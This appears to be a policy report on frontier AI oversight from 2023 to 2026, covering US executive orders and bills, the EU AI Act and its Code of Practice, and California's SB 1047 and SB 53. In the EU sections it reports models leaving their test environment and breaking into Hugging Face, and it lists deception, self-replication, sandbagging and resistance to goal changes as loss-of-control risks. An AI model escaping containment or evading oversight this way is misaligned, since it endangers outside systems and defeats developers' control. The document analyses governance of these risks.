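| Aimed at the problem? | Slightly: mostly misuse and transparency | Partly: thresholds for severe risks, but few safeguards against loss of control |
| Departure from existing policy? | Small: no legal duties | Small in law, large on paper because of the promise not to deploy |
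| Who can undo it? | Any signatory | Any signatory, if it explains why |
| Information? | Some, from reports on new models | Yes: published frameworks that outsiders can compare |
| Effect on the next step? | Little visible | Yes: later laws required frameworks |
| Verdict | Incremental, with symbolic parts | Incremental |

The best-known frameworks predate the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. The summit spread the practice to companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, and gave outsiders a deadline by which to judge the rest.

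The voluntary White House commitments survived President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order, according to Wang and colleagues. No official had to enforce them, so the new administration had no enforcement system to dismantle.

The governments did badly at learning from the voluntary commitments. Biden's executive order came too soon after the first commitments to draw on any experience of them. University researchers, rather than governments, eventually checked whether the companies had complied, more than a year after most of them had signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories should report after six months what they have done to meet each commitment and which of those things they would not have done otherwise. The White House could have asked for such reports in July 2023 without new legislation.

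## Why did US federal oversight appear, vanish and return?

When the White House announced the companies' promises in July 2023, it described them as a first step towards binding obligations. The first such obligation came three months later, on 30 October, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. This very long document mostly gave federal agencies instructions about AI in areas such as hiring, health care and immigration, but Section 4.2 put duties on frontier developers. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order, giving federal agencies a new role in examining unreleased models. It seems to be much stricter in practice than Biden's order, though it is looser on paper.

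### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 applied to companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. The last example is close to the alignment problem, so the drafters clearly had that problem in mind.

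Biden told the commerce secretary to define technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the secretary defined them, developers had to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

Companies had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how they protected both from attackers. They also had to report the results of their red-team tests, including any on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, and what they had done in response. They were not clearly required to run tests, though, so until the government issued guidance on testing, a company that had run none had no results to report.

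Anyone who owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and total power. The duty began at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. At that speed a cluster would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs use perhaps 40 percent of a cluster's theoretical maximum computing speed, so a cluster just large enough to be reported would need about 29 days to train a reportable model. The thresholds for clusters and models were therefore well matched. The government would hear about any cluster that could train a reportable model within roughly a month, even if its owner had announced no plans to train one.

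Biden had no AI statute, so he used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The act is best known for letting presidents direct factories to fill military orders first, but it also lets them collect information about industries that matter to national defence. The Commerce Department had long used this power to survey manufacturers. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine was too small to deter OpenAI or Google, but the prison term might have deterred their executives.

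Critics, most of them Republicans, objected that Congress had never meant the act to cover commercial software. The order's defenders could reply that it demanded only information, which is what the act's survey power is for. No court settled the matter. Even if the order was lawful, the survey power did not let the government stop a release.

### What did the government collect?

The Commerce Department probably collected some information from AI developers, but outsiders don't know what. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report information, and the department ran a pilot survey that year. It never published the answers, but the act generally requires officials to keep such information confidential, so the lack of publication doesn't prove that companies reported nothing.

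In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to report every quarter any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about safety tests and security. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. The comment period ended on 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and the bureau never issued a final rule.

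Companies may also have had little to report about finished models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 was among the first models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and xAI released it in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. The most useful reports would therefore have covered planned training and new clusters.

### The rescission of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of other measures, on the general ground that the previous administration's practices had been unpopular and harmful. In a second order three days later, he argued specifically that existing AI policies were barriers to American innovation. He also called for AI systems free from ideological bias and directed officials to find and undo anything else in Biden's AI policy that obstructed these aims. The White House described the old requirements as unnecessarily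 burdensome.

This complaint isn't very convincing as a description of section 4.2. The rule would have required at most 15 large companies to answer questions every quarter, which is a small burden, and neither of Trump's orders cited evidence that reporting had slowed anyone down. Such evidence would have been hard to find because the permanent rule never took effect. The complaint makes more sense for Biden's order as a whole, which covered far more than frontier safety.

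Much of this oversight outlasted Biden's order. The Defense Production Act remained law, so the Commerce Department could have continued its surveys without the order. The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, as did the institute that ran them, which was renamed in June. The order's 10^26 threshold also survived briefly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the threshold also identified "controlled models" in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Biden administration had issued the week before it left office. The Commerce Department announced in May that it would scrap that rule too.

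The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of its 90 or so recommendations concerned building data centres faster, removing regulations and selling American AI abroad. But the plan also acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems were poorly understood, and that experts often could not explain why a model had produced a particular output. Similar concerns had motivated Biden's order, which the administration had revoked six months earlier, citing only its burdens. The plan recommended government research on interpretability and control, and testing of frontier models for national security risks. It kept voluntary testing and research but left out compulsory reporting.

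### Executive Order 14409

The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model far better at hacking than earlier ones. Until then, officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and had mostly tried to override state safety laws.

Trump was due to sign a new order on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive. He signed it in private on 2 June. By then the government's review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

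Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up the review. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer, because these partners get the model early to strengthen their defences.

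Biden's officials decided which models to examine by counting the operations used in training. Anyone could look up the threshold, and a developer could calculate before training whether a model would cross it. Trump's officials look at what a finished model can do. That is closer to the danger itself, but developers have to ask the government what the threshold is, and the public can't check whether the NSA has applied it consistently.

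The test is also narrow. It would cover a model that was excellent at hacking, even a reliable one, but would miss a model that deceived its developers and was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Neither description has much to do with whether developers can control their own models. CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, has no leading role in the order. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency lead, and they need only consult the Commerce Department.

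The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model is valuable. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and skilled staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers. Involving them would take extra time, which is awkward in a review limited to 30 days.

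### Voluntary on paper

The order explicitly avoids creating a licence. Developers "would be able to" share their models under a "voluntary framework", and nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the arrangement voluntary in form, but pointed to the "significant institutional architecture" that it created. It also called the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release, which overlooks CAISI's work. The intelligence agencies' involvement and the White House's attention were new.

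Agencies had 60 days to design the framework. They produced it in August, but the administration had not published it by 13 October. Conner (2026) wrote that day, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

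Critics call the administration's approach "de facto licensing", and there is some evidence for this. In September, for example, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval before every release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

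In October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. The June order did not include this demand, and Congress has passed no law requiring such audits.

Companies have reasons to comply with requests they could legally refuse. They sell to federal agencies and need the government's goodwill on other matters, from export rules to power for data centres. They may also want the reviews, since a developer that has just seen its own models break into real computer systems might welcome a second opinion. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is complying out of fear or because it agrees.

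Calling the 2026 review a licence still goes a little too far. A licensing system has published conditions, a known penalty for ignoring them and usually a right of appeal, but the review has none of these in public. It is therefore weaker than a licence if a company defies it, but in some ways more powerful while companies comply, because they can't easily challenge a request in court.

### What Congress might put in its place

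By early December 2026, Congress had before it three serious bills to give federal oversight a legal basis. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
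| Who evaluates models? | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards? | No | Yes, through licences | Yes |
| Approval needed before every release? | No | Yes | No, but models must meet the standards |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER bill with Trahan in July, and it went to committee with equal numbers of sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

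The July version gives the most detail on how an emergency power might work. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have contributed by helping with a weapon, by committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. If the danger were imminent, the commerce secretary could suspend the model's development or use for 45 days on a preliminary finding. After a full written finding, the secretary could suspend it for another 90 days, renewable only with new evidence. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

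This procedure would also have limited the government, because it would have been the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a law would have made it harder for the White House to delay a model with a private request.

The July bill also required the largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, argued that the office supervising this process would probably be unprepared and short of resources. An earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, would have resourced CAISI better.

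MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on 3 December in what his office called a "major AI safety package" (Targeted News Service), would go further by requiring approval before release. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. This matters because several of the 2026 incidents involved unreleased models. SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

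Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three, mainly because it is the first to address the speed of development. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". That would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs said the bill is meant to ensure that safety "never depends on a company's promise" (the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

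Most of SAFE AI would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. At the rate the British institute measured, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete unaided would grow nearly fivefold before the main rules applied.

The unsolved problem is also an obstacle for the two stronger bills. Officials who have to approve models need a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones, and nobody has a reliable test of alignment. They could still reject models that failed the available tests, but approval would be weaker evidence of safety than the public might assume. The July version of FRONTIER set no fixed level of safety and left verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a standard that is easier to write into a bill than to apply.

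None of the three bills is likely to pass soon. Any that haven't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### Does 10^26 still find the frontier?

The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), still defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a strong reason to doubt that threshold in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

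Developers have learned to get more out of each operation. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that rate had held for the three years after Biden signed his order, the same performance would have needed

10^26 ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ 10^26 ÷ 22.6 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 operations,

which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. The estimate is uncertain and says nothing directly about dangerous capabilities, but a fixed threshold clearly lets more capable models through every year.

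In 2025 people worried more that a fixed threshold would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with each year adding more than the last. Many of those models would be far behind the leaders. A fixed threshold can also miss an efficient model at the frontier while covering an inefficient one well behind it. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold defined relative to the largest training run so far, which would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. This would limit the number of models covered but would not solve the problem Kaplan described.

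The July version of FRONTIER let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, as the LessWrong post noted, so it addressed only the risk of covering too many models. Biden's order was better designed because it let the commerce secretary change the technical conditions in either direction.

Some of FRONTIER's duties apply to developers rather than individual models, which would limit the damage. Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic has presumably trained at least one model above the threshold. That would make it a frontier developer, and its spending would bring it further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. But it would not have to publish the bill's transparency report for a new model below the threshold, however capable.

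Kaplan added that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had usually been too high. Outsiders were guessing a figure that section 4.2 would have required companies to disclose for their largest models. So the threshold has become a poor way to decide which models are dangerous, but the government would still learn something by asking developers how much computation they use.

### The five questions, three times

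| Question | 2023: reporting requirement | 2025: rescission and Action Plan | 2026: review before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the problem? | Partly: test results, including on self-replication | The rescission was not; the plan recommended some research | Mainly hacking; the auditors may look more widely |
| Departure from existing policy? | Moderate: the first federal duty on frontier developers | Moderate: removed that duty | Small on paper, large in practice |
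| Who can undo it? | The president, with a signature | The president, with a signature | The president; also companies, at an unknown cost |
| Information? | Some, but confidential | Only what companies volunteered | Yes, but largely classified |
| Effect on the next step? | None visible from the reports | None visible | Possibly: MONITOR resembles it |
| Verdict | Incremental | Close to neglect | Incremental on paper, probably not in practice |

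Biden's rule is almost a textbook small step. It required a handful of companies to provide information and left the technical conditions open to revision. It fails only on the fifth question, because the government stopped requiring the information before it could show that it had learned anything. Legislators in California and New York later took the 10^26 threshold from the text of the order, not from what companies had reported under it.

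The record for 2025 is harder to judge. The administration dropped a measure aimed partly at the problem without replacing it and without evidence that it had failed, which is neglect by the test's definition. But CAISI continued testing models, and the Action Plan recommended relevant research. Because the verdict covers a government's whole record, these count slightly in the administration's favour. The administration kept the parts of the policy that were voluntary for companies.

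The verdict for 2026 depends on whether a developer can ignore the review and release its model without consequences, which the government has not made public. If it can, the order is another small, reversible step. If it needs the White House's permission, the United States acquired something close to a licensing system within months, without a vote in Congress. That would be too sharp a change from existing policy to call incremental, even though the president could end it as easily as he ended Biden's order.

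## Was the EU AI Act a large step or a small one?

Of all the measures that governments adopted between 2023 and 2025, the EU AI Act has the best claim to be a large step. It applies in all 27 member states and allows fines based on a company's worldwide turnover. Nobody in Brussels can end it with a signature, as an American president can end federal oversight of AI. But legislators added its rules on frontier models late, and nobody could enforce those rules for a year after they took effect.

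### How frontier models got into the law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021 and modelled it on EU product-safety law. For toys, lifts and medical devices, the EU legislates broad safety requirements, standards bodies work out the technical details, and manufacturers show that a product conforms before they sell it. The Commission took the same approach to AI systems, with rules that depended on a system's intended use. It wanted to ban a few uses, regulate "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and leave most others alone. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no particular intended use.

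In December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states' governments agreed to extend some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, with the details to follow. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted for duties on the models themselves. By the autumn, negotiators for the two sides were moving towards a two-tier compromise that would place heavier duties on the most powerful models.

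France, Germany and Italy then nearly blocked it. In a joint paper that November, they argued that the danger lay in how people used AI, so the law should regulate uses and leave the models to "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would publish basic information about their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. In practice this would have been much like the White House commitments. France and Germany each had a national developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

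Their argument works well for many harms. For example, a model is less dangerous when it writes job advertisements than when it rejects applicants. But the argument works badly for alignment, because a fault in a model carries over into every product built on it, and a small company that builds such a product can't retrain the model.

The final deal, in December 2023, kept both tiers. The three governments got a code of practice as the main way to comply, along with lighter duties for most open-source models. The threshold for the upper tier was high enough that probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had crossed it. Even so, Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators were issuing.

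### The duties on the largest models

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. An upper tier covers models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes a model is in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

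The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, who decide by simple majority (Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). It can also change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. Unlike the regulator proposed in the July version of FRONTIER, the Commission can move the threshold in either direction. It had not moved the threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

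Companies with models in the upper tier have four further duties:

- They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks.
- They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- They must protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

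The Act's preamble repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about control and alignment. Negotiators reached their deal five weeks after Bletchley, so the control problem went from a declaration to the text of a law unusually fast.

The duty to evaluate, as quoted in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), refers to protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". That standard works for lifts, which the best available engineering makes safe. But the best available alignment tests can't show that a model is safe, so a company could comply in full and still release a dangerous one. The duty to reduce risks covers some of that gap, but the Act leaves open how far a company must reduce them.

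### The Code of Practice

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Independent experts wrote it after consulting around a thousand companies, researchers and other groups. The chairs responsible for the safety and security chapter included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, whose roundtable at Bletchley had wanted governments to concentrate on AI already in use.

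A developer that follows the safety chapter does roughly this:

1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The Act itself requires this step.
2. It writes a safety framework, much like those the companies promised at Seoul, and sends it to the AI Office. The framework divides each risk into tiers.
3. It examines four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. It also has to look for others.
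4. It tests the model and normally brings in independent evaluators. It can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched and found nobody qualified.
5. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin, and goes ahead only if they are.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model that justifies this decision.
7. It watches what happens after release and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach and ten for a death.

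The chapter defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to goal changes among the possible causes. Developers have to study what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and design tests that make it harder for a model to underperform on purpose. Biden's order and the Seoul commitments contained nothing as specific.

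The chapter is much vaguer about safeguards against loss of control. It suggests, for example, making a model's written reasoning easier to inspect, or preventing the model from undermining other safeguards, and leaves the choice to the developer. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in the companies' own frameworks. The drafters could hardly have prescribed a reliable method when none existed, but they could have defined the risk tiers instead of leaving that to each company. Unlike under the Seoul commitments, a regulator can now challenge a company's choices.

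The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. So Mistral accepted the kind of rules France had tried to protect it from. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the original signatories.

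A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the law. Under *Article 55*, it has to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta, which did not sign, therefore gained some freedom to choose its methods but has to explain them without relying on the Code.

### A year of duties without powers

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The frontier models of early 2025 will be long out of date by then, so the duties may never matter for many of them.

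During the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which companies explain their practices and officials suggest improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice", even though the Commission now has stronger ones.

The limits of this approach became clear in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and European officials wanted to examine it. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI meanwhile offered the Commission access to its own new model. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, could say only that the EU would make sure it got access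 to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August. Anthropic later offered the cybersecurity agency access. Until August, the EU had a binding law but depended on a company's goodwill about as much as Britain did.

A staff shortage was one justification for a slow start. After the Mythos announcement, the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

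### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, compared with at most $1 million under California's SB 53.

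The powers took effect just after a serious test case. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own at the end of the month. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. OpenAI also notified the EU under the Act. If Benifei is right, the reporting duty worked, but too slowly to inform officials before the public.

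The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that officials wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies also got questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

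In September Regnier was blunter, telling the developers to "get their house in order" and noting that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting about the loss-of-control incidents, where it also discussed whether models were becoming harder to monitor and the prospect of AI improving itself (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

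Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. In November the Commission requested further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were harder to monitor.

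Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter asking EU leaders to go further, starting with evaluations, followed if necessary by fines and removal from the market. Its signatories, who include Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those claims. Checking seems the more urgent request, because fines are of little use if the regulator has to take a company's word for whether it broke the rules.

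Three months is not long, and regulators normally ask questions before imposing penalties. Unlike most official measures in this period, these questions also directly concern the control problem.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers quoted in coverage of the investigation argue that it therefore doesn't cover the incidents. The exemption makes sense for ordinary products such as toasters, because a prototype in a laboratory endangers few people and the manufacturer can fix it before selling it.

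The text also supports the opposite reading. The duty to assess systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that a model's life begins with its main training run and that the duties apply from then on. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although the Act defines such testing as deliberate, and neither company intended its models to reach outside systems.

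A court may eventually have to decide. If the companies are right, the law has a large gap, because a badly aligned model could do harm before anyone has decided to release it. Legislators would have to amend the law to close that gap, since the Commission can't do it with guidelines.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments intended to simplify the Act. The Parliament passed the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

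| Part of the Act | Before | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Four months longer for systems already on sale |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Ensure a sufficient level | Take measures to support it |
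| Sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | Banned |
| Threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 operations | Unchanged |
| Enforcement against frontier developers | From 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explains the amendments, mentions no cut to the duties to evaluate frontier models, protect them from attack, reduce their risks or report incidents. However, the Commission loses the power to approve a code formally, which could have given the Code of Practice general validity across the EU. The preamble calls this power unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect", and companies can still rely on any code that has been found adequate.

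The Omnibus also strengthens the AI Office by giving it sole responsibility for most AI products whose developer also made the underlying model. OpenAI, for example, would mostly answer to one regulator for both ChatGPT and the model behind it. The preamble calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but doesn't specify a number.

The delays in the Omnibus leave the Act's rules for frontier models almost unchanged. They matter for other parts of the Act, such as the protections for job applicants whom an algorithm might unfairly reject. People who describe the Omnibus as Europe's retreat from AI safety are mostly talking about those parts.

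The official reason for the delays resembles Lindblom's case for small steps. According to the preamble, experience with the parts of the Act already in force can inform the parts still to come. That experience was that technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was the previous August. This is decent evidence that the EU could not have enforced the high-risk rules on time, but it can't show whether the rules were too strict, because they had never applied to anyone.

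### The case on each side

The Act is a large step in several ways. Before it, no European law required a developer to test a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities or to tell a government if one escaped. The duties apply to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. They can be repealed only if the Commission proposes it and both the Parliament and a large majority of member states agree. The Omnibus went through the same procedure and took eight months, even though most of those involved wanted it.

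But much of the content was familiar. The basic method comes from decades of product-safety law, and leading companies had already promised or begun the frameworks, tests and reports in the Code's safety chapter. Developers don't need permission to release a model. The Commission can adjust the threshold without amending the law, and it can weaken the rules in practice by never moving from dialogue with developers to enforcement.

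This last possibility makes the difficulty of repeal less informative. A future Commission that wanted to spare American companies could stop asking them for information, with almost no legal consequences. The duties would remain, however, and a later Commission could enforce them again without new legislation, whereas no comparable duties remained after Biden's reporting requirement ended.

### The five questions

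| Question | Duties on frontier models | Code of Practice | Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the problem? | Yes: systemic risks, including loss of control | Yes, though vague on safeguards | No, apart from a stronger AI Office |
| Departure from existing policy? | Large in law, moderate for the leading companies | Small: it explains existing duties | Small: mostly later dates |
| Who can undo it? | Parliament and member states, on a Commission proposal | Signatories can leave but remain bound by the Act | The same legislators |
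| Information? | Yes: incident reports and answers to formal requests, mostly confidential | Yes: a report on each model | None about frontier models |
| Effect on the next step? | Some: incidents led to further questions | Too early to judge | None yet |
| Verdict | Non-incremental | Incremental | Outside the test |

The Act's duties count as non-incremental mainly because they are hard to undo. By Lindblom's looser standard, they would probably be incremental. The EU seems to have applied them incrementally, with a year of talks, then requests for information, then more requests.

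The Act also fits punctuated equilibrium better than the American measures do. The Commission drafted it when AI was getting less attention, but legislators added the chapter on frontier models in response to the surge of attention after ChatGPT. When they reopened the law two and a half years later, they rewrote much of the older part and barely changed that chapter.

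## Why did California and New York pass narrower laws than first proposed?

European legislators barely changed their rules for frontier models after adopting them, while California and New York made most of their cuts before adoption. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a frontier safety bill called SB 1047 in September 2024, commissioned a report from experts, and a year later signed a much weaker bill, SB 53. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. California's move from the veto to a smaller law was partly a result of learning, but the expert report mostly led legislators to add duties to the bill. They later removed or weakened many of these after industry groups objected.

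### What the two California bills required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dealt mainly with what a model might do. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

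SB 53 mainly regulates what developers disclose. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they decide what to promise on each of its ten topics. The topics, listed in the bill text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), include cybersecurity and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
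|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 training operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some expensive modified versions | Over 10^26 training operations |
| Companies | All developers of such models, and operators of large computing clusters | All developers of such models, but most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to stop training and every copy they control | No requirement |
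| Audits | Every year from 2026, by an outside auditor | None, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
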